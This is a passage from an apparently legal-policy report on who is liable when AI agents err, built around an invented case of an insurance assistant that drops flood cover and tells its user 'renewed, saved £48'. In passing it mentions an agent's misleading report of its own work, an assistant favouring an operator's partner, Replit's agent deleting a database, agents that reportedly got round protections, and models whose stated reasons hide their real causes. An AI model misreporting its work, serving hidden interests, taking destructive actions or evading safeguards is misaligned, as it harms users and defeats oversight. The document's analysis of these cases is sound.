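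A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an assistant to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The assistant pays $350 to a seller that has a commission deal with the operator, though another seller offers the same model for $300. The assistant stays within the user's limit but is disloyal. The insurance assistant's partner instruction raises the same problem. Desai and Riedl also note that the rules OpenAI published in February 2025 required its models to put the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. In legal terms, an assistant built on those rules looks more like the operator's agent than the user's.

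One proposal is for developers to train models to avoid conflicts of interest and to disclose that they are AI agents. Under this proposal, an assistant would also explain what it plans to do before it takes an irreversible step, so the user can still correct it. The proposal treats explanations more cautiously as evidence of liability, because they may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The proposed behaviors are sensible design goals, but a user can't sue to enforce them unless a contract, a statute or a court makes them legal duties.

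Desai and Riedl think fears of rogue shopping agents overlook the controls that online commerce already has. An agent can't buy anything unless a seller's software accepts the order, and credit card companies protect buyers. These controls are a good answer to the fear that an agent will order a thousand pizzas, but they don't help much with the insurance renewal, where the seller and the payment company had no reason to object.

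### The company can be an agent

The assistant can't be a legal agent, but its operator can. Insurance brokers are usually the customer's agents and owe the customer care and loyalty. An operator that offers to choose and buy a policy does much the same job. Even if its terms describe the product as a mere tool, a court would also consider what the operator did.

Someone who earns a commission for arranging a deal doesn't always owe the customer a duty of loyalty. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* on car dealers who arranged loans for buyers and took commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers didn't owe the buyers this duty, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling a car. It did find one customer's loan unfair, partly because of the size of the undisclosed commission. An insurance assistant with nothing of its own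 to sell looks more like a broker than a car dealer, so the customer has a fairly good argument that the assistant's operator owed them loyalty.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be an agent of the businesses that use its product. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected each time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated because of race, age and disability, and Workday answered that it was not the employer.

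In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let most of Mobley's case against Workday continue. She found that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday could be the employers' agent under federal discrimination law because they had let it decide which candidates to reject or move forward, a traditional part of hiring. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could escape the law by delegating such decisions to a supplier. She saw no reason to treat software's decisions differently from people's. In May 2025, the court allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminated.

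The court's reasoning would help the insurance customer only indirectly, because it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. But the court focused on the job the employers had delegated, not on whether a person or a program performed it. If other courts do the same, an operator that takes over a broker's job will find it hard to argue that it only supplied software.

### Negligence and the "autonomous" defence

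A customer without a contract can sometimes sue for negligence. The customer must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to meet it. English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, but they do so when the defendant took responsibility for the customer's affairs. An operator that offers to arrange insurance has probably taken on that responsibility. A claim against the model developer would be much harder because the developer never dealt with the customer.

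*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision about a company's chatbot. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's rule that the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and, as Desai and Riedl recount, argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives".

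A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, which in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

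*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and the case was simple because the chatbot's words were on record and plainly wrong. The reasoning about the linked page matters more for agents. An operator might argue that the insurance customer could have opened the policy document and found the exclusion. Citing *Moffatt*, the customer could reply that someone who reads "renewed, saved £48" shouldn't have to check whether the service did its job.

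If the loss came from the model's judgement, the customer must still show that the operator was careless. In a 1947 shipping case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test as a comparison. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. English courts consider similar factors without the algebra. Suppose the assistant handles a million renewals a year and wrongly drops flood cover in one in a thousand. If one in 200 of those homes floods and each loss is £30,000, the expected loss is

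1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 × £30,000 = £150,000 a year

If a reliable check on flood cover costs £40,000 a year and prevents all of this, leaving it out looks careless. The operator could have decided whether to include the check without knowing how the model weighs exclusions, but only if it had measured how often the cover disappeared.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the loss, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else shares the fault, so the law doesn't make operators liable for every mistake. If the renewal had happened in California, the operator couldn't have argued that the model acted on its own, and the dispute would have been about whether the operator should have foreseen the mistake and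 added a check.

### Defective products

Under product liability, a customer usually doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can't use its contract terms to avoid this liability.

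Because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence, the directive also lets a court order it to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut either presumption.

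These rules could help a claimant obtain a system prompt or a trace. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so an operator that deletes its traces every night may have little to disclose. The claimant would then need to rely on the presumption for complex cases, or on a separate duty on the operator to keep records.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It could cover the cost of recovering family photos that an assistant deleted, but not the loss of the business database that Replit's agent deleted. The insurance customer would have trouble even in an EU country, because the flood damaged the house and the assistant caused only the lack of a payout, which is a purely financial loss that the directive excludes. Many bad bookings, purchases and payments also cause only financial loss.

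The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Consumers who lose only money because of an agent therefore depend mainly on contract and consumer law.

### What UK regulators expect

Consumer law applies to the operator's own statements and practices. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on AI agents and consumer law on 9 March 2026, according to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*. At an event in Parliament, the CMA's Karen Croxson said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do (DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*). "Renewed, saved £48" could count as misleading because it presents a worse policy as a saving. The CMA can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer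 law and require them to compensate customers, but it has to choose which cases to pursue.

On 30 October the CMA, the FCA, Ofcom and the data protection regulator issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). On 16 November they wrote to ministers through the DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect from firms that launch such products. Loosemore's blog post *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore welcomes the regulators' approach but criticises the government for having no equivalent position on agents that deal with public services.

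A week later, the FCA published more specific guidance for finance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it. Firms must understand how much autonomy the system has and control its risks as it runs. The FCA's existing Consumer Duty also requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The trade journalist O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits.

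The guidance also covers firms that customers' agents contact. An insurer, for example, should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer consented to, and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities that would create. An insurer that followed this advice would have a reason to ask about flood cover before selling the £362 policy.

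A company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. Arranging insurance generally requires FCA authorisation in the UK, and customers of authorised firms can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. The ombudsman can ask the firm for its records and order it to pay, so the operator would face the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Customers of an unauthorised operator generally can't do this and may have to go to court, so whether the operator needed authorisation may matter more to many people with a flooded house than any theory of agency.

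### Terms that move the risk to users

Regulators were telling companies that they remain responsible, and several large US banks were telling customers the same. In October, Citi said that it doesn't let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America was limiting agents' access until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, and JPMorgan Chase also planned to block them. The banks also had a commercial interest in restricting agents, since lenders had told regulators that agents might move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

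In November, Citi changed its online agreement to warn customers against using third-party AI agents and to hold them responsible for what those agents do on their behalf (PYMNTS, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes the terms as treating everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). Wells Fargo made a similar change, also in November (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

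These terms may not change much for an agent's ordinary mistakes. The US rules on electronic payments protect customers from unauthorised transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The rules were written for people, and it isn't settled how they apply when software run by an operator makes the transfer. Still, a bank can reasonably argue that it can't see what the customer told the agent and should be able to rely on a valid instruction.

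A hacked agent is different, because the customer never authorised the thief. Federal law limits what customers lose through unauthorised transfers, for example to $50 if they promptly report a stolen card. A bank can't remove these protections by contract, or make customers pay more because they were careless. So a term that always made customers pay for hacked agents would conflict with the law, at least where a court finds the transfer unauthorised. The bank might argue that the customer chose to share the login, so the outcome could depend on how the thief got in.

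UK banks would have even less room to shift losses onto customers. They must normally refund unauthorised payments, and a customer who was neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent can lose at most £35. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a contract term doesn't bind consumers if it unfairly creates a significant imbalance against them. A term that made customers bear losses from their agent's mistakes might pass this test, but one that also covered fraud by strangers probably wouldn't. Regulators are already examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

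The operator's own terms deserve at least as much attention. Desai and Riedl expect that companies offering AI agents will disclaim perfect operation, as software companies usually do. A customer could then face disclaimers from both the bank and the operator. The bank's is easier to justify because the bank only carried out a payment, while the operator wrote the prompt, chose the model and decided which checks to run.

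### Who should pay?

Most of the routes above depend on proving that somebody was careless, disloyal or in breach of contract. Reformers have suggested three main ways to make compensation easier to get.

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for certain losses even if it had taken reasonable care. This has a large practical advantage for systems that people can only partly inspect, because the customer would need just two documents, the original request and the policy that the assistant bought. The claim wouldn't depend on whether the code cut the exclusion, the model misjudged it or the operator favoured a partner, so nobody would have to read the model's reasoning or internal computation. The operator would also have a reason to find the cause, since it would keep paying until it fixed the problem.

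Operators could fairly object that they would have to compensate every disappointed customer. Someone who asked for "the best policy" could decide after a flood that the request obviously included flood cover. A narrower rule would make the operator strictly liable only when the agent breaks an explicit instruction and the user didn't knowingly agree to the change. Small operators would still face higher costs and might withdraw useful products, but they could avoid most claims by using code to check that the agent follows explicit instructions.

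Shared liability would divide the loss among the companies involved. In 2025 interface, a Berlin think tank, proposed moving responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It drew on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the self-driving system. Industry participants at a series of DRCF events also called for tiers of accountability and a clear "issuer of record" for each agent.

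The comparison with cars works well when one company trains the model and offers the agent. It works less well for the insurance assistant, because the model developer supplied one component and couldn't see that the operator's code had cut the exclusion or that no later step checked the policy. The operator was in the best position to prevent the loss in all three versions of the story. A court could still make the developer contribute if the developer had hidden a known flaw in the model from operators.

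Dividing the loss also shouldn't force the customer to claim from several companies. If the law made the operator 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent, the customer would have to collect £20,643.70 from one and £8,847.30 from the other. It would be better to let the customer claim the full £29,491 from the operator, which could then recover the developer's share. The two companies have a contract with each other and much better access to the evidence than the customer does.

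Neither rule helps if the operator has no money. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* discusses compulsory insurance or a pooled compensation fund for those who deploy certain high-risk AI systems, as an alternative to making the AI a legal person. The cost depends heavily on whether many agents fail at once. The first column of this table uses the invented figures from the negligence example. The second column shows a case where a faulty model update drops flood cover from a tenth of all policies in an unusually wet year.

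| | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Policies that wrongly lose flood cover | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Affected homes that flood | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Total loss at £30,000 per home | £150,000 | £150 million |
| Loss per renewal | £0.15 | £150 |

In an ordinary year, the operator could cover its customers' losses for 15 pence per renewal, before the liability insurer's costs and profit. In the bad year, the loss is a thousand times greater. Covering many operators wouldn't spread that risk well, because most of them rely on the same few model families. The insurer would probably cap its payments, and a pooled fund could cover part of the rest.

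Compulsory liability insurance would work best alongside a strict duty to follow explicit instructions, because it pays only when the operator is liable. It would also give insurers a financial reason to inspect the product early. Before setting a premium, an insurer could demand an outside audit, which no individual customer could do.

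## What do transparency laws require, and what do they leave out?

Suppose the customer with the flooded house applies for a £30,000 loan for repairs, and a lender's AI model rejects the application. The customer would like to know the reasons for both this decision and the insurance assistant's earlier choice, since both were costly. The lender probably owes an explanation in the EU and the United States. The insurance assistant's operator owes much less, because most of these laws protect people when an institution decides something about them and rarely cover choices that a person's own software makes for them.

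The customer lives in the UK, but much of the relevant law comes from elsewhere, so this section assumes both companies also serve customers in the EU and the United States.

### Four kinds of duty

Transparency laws may require a company to tell people that AI is in use, explain a decision, keep records and let a person oversee the system, or publish safety information about a model.

| Duty | Main rules | Applies from |
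|---|---|---|
| Tell people that AI is in use | EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain a decision | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| Explain a decision | EU AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Explain a decision | California's automated-decision rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Explain a decision | Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless something delays it |
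| Keep records and allow oversight | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Publish safety information | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| Publish safety information | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 |

The later EU dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems in a list of uses, including credit and hiring, by sixteen months to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start in August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, a unit of the European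 Commission.

The Omnibus does little to regulate AI agents specifically. "Agentic AI" appears under "other emerging AI technologies" in an annex of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but this entry creates no separate duties concerning agents.

### Telling people that AI is in use

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a system that interacts directly with people to let them know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The insurance customer already knew this, so the duty is more useful to people on the other side of the deal. If the assistant phones an insurer's call centre, the employee who answers should learn that the caller is software. If the assistant only exchanges data with the insurer's computers, there is nobody to tell. The AI Agent Index had found no documented practice of disclosing AI use to the people an agent deals with for most products,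 so many companies may have had to change what they do or at least document it.

Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a way that other software can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Implementation Timeline* (2026). The mark shows that a machine wrote "renewed, saved £48", but not that the sentence doesn't mention the flood cover.

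From December 2027, Article 26 will also require companies such as the lender to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them.

### Which systems are high-risk?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a regulated product or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. That list covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. It includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not for home insurance. Even a home insurer's own pricing model would therefore fall outside the list, and the customer's assistant is even less like the uses it covers.

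Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from the high-risk label, for example if they perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. The lender can't use this exception because it never covers systems that profile people, and credit scoring is profiling.

Classification depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An assistant advertised for booking travel, sorting mail and renewing insurance has no purpose on the list of high-risk uses. A user asking it to rank job applicants doesn't by itself make the whole product a high-risk system. The provider can also prohibit hiring and credit uses in its terms. So the provider of an assistant that can do almost anything may have fewer duties than the provider of a product that does one listed task, even if the assistant can do that task too.

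The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. According to its preamble, a system meant solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function, so building the insurance assistant into a smart speaker wouldn't make the assistant high-risk.

### Who is the provider?

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system professionally. The company behind the insurance assistant rents the model, but it is the provider of the assistant because it wrote the prompt and the code and sells the result under its own brand. The model's developer is the provider of the model, and since August 2025 the act has required such developers to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. The customer is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the act excludes people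 who use AI for private purposes.

A company can become a provider by changing what a system is for. If the lender set up a general-purpose assistant to screen loan applicants, Article 25 would make the lender the provider of a high-risk system. The lender would then have to meet the design requirements as well as a deployer's duties. It couldn't properly document the system without help from the assistant's original provider, which would have to cooperate and supply technical information unless it had clearly ruled out this sort of conversion. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule.

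### Records and oversight

Four articles set out what the lender's system will need:

- Article 12 requires it to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let the lender interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias.
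- Article 26 requires the lender to assign competent, trained people to that oversight and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties would help an investigator, but they don't require a complete trace. Article 12 doesn't list the full prompt or the rejected options among the events to record, so a compliant log could lack the one field needed to settle a dispute. The six-month retention period is also too short for harms that take longer to appear. The flood came eleven months after the renewal, so even if Article 26 had covered the insurance assistant, its operator could have deleted the logs five months before anyone needed them. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for is a modest safeguard, given how often people in experiments approved bad actions.

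Older systems have a large exemption. If the lender puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply until the design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. That gives lenders a reason to launch early and change little afterwards. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product would count as a significant change, but it probably would, since a new model may decide differently on the same loan application.

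Regulators may learn more than customers do. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order companies to retain data and provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It can also bring in outside auditors and fine companies that refuse. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model only when the same company or corporate group developed both. ChatGPT Agent seems to meet that condition, but a national authority would supervise the insurance assistant because its operator rents the model. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it couldn't simply give a trace to a customer who wants compensation.

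### What explanation does the lender owe?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus didn't change this article's start date, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027. The lender's customer probably can't rely on it before then.

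Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and, for these decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies normally have a month to answer a request.

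In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice decided who owes that information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how it was calculated.

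After the *SCHUFA* ruling, it is harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score. The ruling is an imperfect basis for making model developers answerable too, even though operators rely strongly on their output. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas a developer that rents out a model usually processes customers' data on the operator's instructions.

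In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice described what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

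An invented lender shows what this means. It scores applicants as

score = 500 + 5 × (income in £1,000s) − 5 × (debts in £1,000s)

and lends to anyone with 600 or more. The flooded customer earns £28,000 and owes £12,000, so the score is 500 + 140 − 60 = 580, and the lender refuses. It could explain: "We would have approved your application if your debts had been £8,000 instead of £12,000." The customer can check the figure, correct it if it is wrong, or pay off some debt. Few people could do more with the formula.

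The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy if the lender uses a language model. The lender can't simply rely on the model's stated reasons, because models in the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues sometimes left out what had changed their decisions. To give an honest explanation, the lender would have to vary the application and count how often the decision changed. This duty is much easier to meet with a coded formula, which is a legal argument for the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends.

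*Dun & Bradstreet* also requires a company that considers part of the answer a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

These rulings don't bind UK courts, though judges may consider them. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some of its restrictions on automated decisions, according to the law firm Howes Percival. UK lenders must still let people contest significant automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

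### What could the insurance customer get from a data request?

The operator of the assistant holds personal data, so the customer can send it an Article 15 request as well. The answer should include the customer's original request to the assistant, the address and the purchase. It should probably also include the six quotes, since each insurer calculated its price for this customer's home. The customer could then find the £371 quote needed to claim compensation.

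The customer is less likely to receive other parts of the trace. The system prompt is the same for every customer, so it contains no data about this one. The paragraph that excluded flood damage describes a policy rather than a person. A customer might argue that both are necessary to understand the personal data, but the operator could reasonably disagree.

Article 22 might also apply to the assistant, because nobody reviewed the purchase and it had the legal effect of binding the customer to a contract. The operator would answer that the customer asked for this service, so the decision was necessary for its own contract with the customer. The customer could then ask for human intervention, but after the flood a person at the operator could only confirm that the policy was wrong.

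An explanation would help little even if the operator owed one, because the *Dun & Bradstreet* approach explains a decision by varying the person's data. The operator could truthfully write, "If your limit had been £350, we would not have bought this policy." But changing the customer's address or limit would not reveal that the code had cut a paragraph or that the prompt favoured a partner. Someone would have to vary the insurers' documents and the operator's instructions to find those causes.

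### Decisions about a person and decisions for a person

The lender uses the customer's data to decide whether to lend, and it might treat the customer unfairly or rely on a false record. The rights to see the data, learn how it affected the decision and ask for a human reviewer are well suited to these risks.

The assistant judges insurance policies on the customer's behalf. It can have accurate data about the customer and still misread the market. It may also serve someone else's interests or follow the customer's instructions badly. The customer needs to know what the assistant read, what it rejected and who was paying its operator, and these are not mainly questions about personal data.

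A single choice can be of both kinds. If a landlord's AI assistant selects a tenant, it decides for the landlord and about the applicants. The applicants may have rights against the landlord, while the landlord has few against the assistant's operator. Human review also helps the insurance customer less than it helps a rejected borrower, because the borrower needs access to someone with authority at the lender, while the insurance customer already had the authority to choose but lacked the facts.

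### What the UK's data regulator is asking

By October 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the regulator's technology director, Richard Nevinson, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Ten large developers had also changed, or committed to changing, how they handle personal data. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that these were enquiries and commitments, and that nobody had been found in breach.

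The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents ran from 8 October to 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out how the regulator currently interprets the law. The document creates no binding duties, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO would take into account when enforcing the law.

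The ICO's detailed questions come close to describing what the insurance customer lacks. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, eight of them about transparency, more than any other theme. The ICO asks about summaries after a task, audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, and tamper-evident logs that record the agent's identity with each action. If the code turned these into expectations, UK customers could get something like a trace without a new act of Parliament. However, the ICO can only go as far as data protection law does, and a record of whose data an agent used may not show which version of the insurer's policy it applied.

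In November the ICO applied existing law to advertising in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Its central finding was that language models and agents create no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising. People must be able to recognise an advertisement and understand how their prompts may affect which ones they see. These requirements are hard to apply to the partner instruction. A chatbot that recommends a sponsored policy can label it, but an assistant that quietly buys one may never show the customer anything they would recognise as an advertisement.

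### State laws in America

California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated tools to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice beforehand, usually offer a way to opt out, and explain on request how the tool worked and what it decided. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not home insurance. Businesses may decide for themselves to leave trade secrets out of the explanation, whereas in the EU an authority would have to weigh that choice first.

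Even lenders may owe less under these rules than it seems, because the underlying privacy act exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers. An older federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, does more for rejected borrowers. It requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them, whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision.

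Colorado's AI law shows how unstable the newer laws are. The state passed the first broad American AI law in 2024, due to start in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the remaining requirements concern transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

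The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision about a consumer in certain areas of life. Companies must make disclosures after an adverse outcome, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) summarises as a decision that materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or leads to a materially worse price or other term. A lender's refusal clearly reduces access. Losing flood cover is also a materially worse term, so a lawyer might argue that the law covers the insurance assistant. But no institution decided anything about the customer, because an insurer was willing to sell flood cover for £371 and the assistant didn't buy it.

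California, New York and Illinois also have laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information, but these laws don't cover each product built on those models. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The laws are meant for disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A faulty update that cost homeowners £150 million in flood cover over a year would fall well short of that threshold. An operator may learn something from the published frameworks about how a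 developer tests its models, but nothing about an individual renewal.

Federal action could remove some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't overturn a state law by itself; that takes Congress or a court. Colorado's law faces more immediate risks. Skadden notes that its January start depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

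### One customer, two decisions

The table applies the main rules to the same person. The first four rows concern EU law and the rest American law.

| Rule | The assistant buys the £362 policy | The lender's model refuses the loan |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50: say that people are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | Only if the applicant deals directly with the AI |
| AI Act, Articles 12–14, 26 and 86: logs, oversight, explanation | No, because the use isn't on the high-risk list | Yes, in practice from December 2027, unless the system is older and unchanged |
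| GDPR, Article 15: copy of personal data | Yes, probably including the rejected quotes but not the system prompt | Yes, including the score |
| GDPR, Article 22: human intervention and the logic of the decision | Arguable, and the answer would probably miss the cause | Yes, if no person had a meaningful part |
| California's automated-decision rules | No, because insurance isn't covered | Lending is covered, but much of a lender's data is exempt |
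| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes, the specific reasons |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Nothing about this purchase | Nothing about this refusal |

The lender's column has gaps, mostly because of exemptions and rules that take effect late. The most useful entry in the assistant's column is a right that long predates shopping agents, and it applies only because an insurer's quote is personal data. If the assistant had bought a washing machine at a fixed price, the rejected offers would be the same for everybody, so the customer might have no right to see them.

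### Are new duties necessary?

The argument that existing law is enough is strongest in insurance. Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, a company that sells or arranges insurance must establish the customer's demands and needs, and any policy it proposes must be consistent with them. A policy without flood cover is not consistent with a request to keep that cover, whether a person or software chose it. The directive can also apply to websites that rank policies if customers can buy through them. Intermediaries must disclose whether they earn a commission, and home insurance customers must receive a short standard document with a section headed "What is not insured?". UK rules grew out of the same directive.

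Consumer law adds a general ban on misleading customers, and contract law adds a duty of reasonable care, so a new statute might mostly repeat duties companies already have. It would also take years. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect, and the EU postponed much of its own. A regulator can publish guidance faster and update it when products change.

Both sides can cite the ICO, which found no need for new data protection requirements in advertising but conceded in its call for evidence that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" of agents. Neely, who had argued that existing law covers most harms from agents, now thinks it is an open question whether that law works well enough in practice.

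The argument for new duties is mainly about evidence. A customer's right to a suitable insurance policy is hard to enforce if they can't show what the assistant did. Insurance is also unusually well regulated. Someone whose assistant books the wrong hotel or deletes the wrong folder isn't protected by a demands-and-needs test or a standard summary of exclusions, and may get little from a data request.

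The law could give users a right to the trace. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) suggests that the service an agent deals with should issue a receipt, so that the user can see, stop and challenge what was done in their name. A receipt from the insurer would prove the purchase, but the insurer can't know which options the assistant rejected. The operator would have to supply the rest of the trace: the request, the documents as the model received them, the options, the full prompt and the output.

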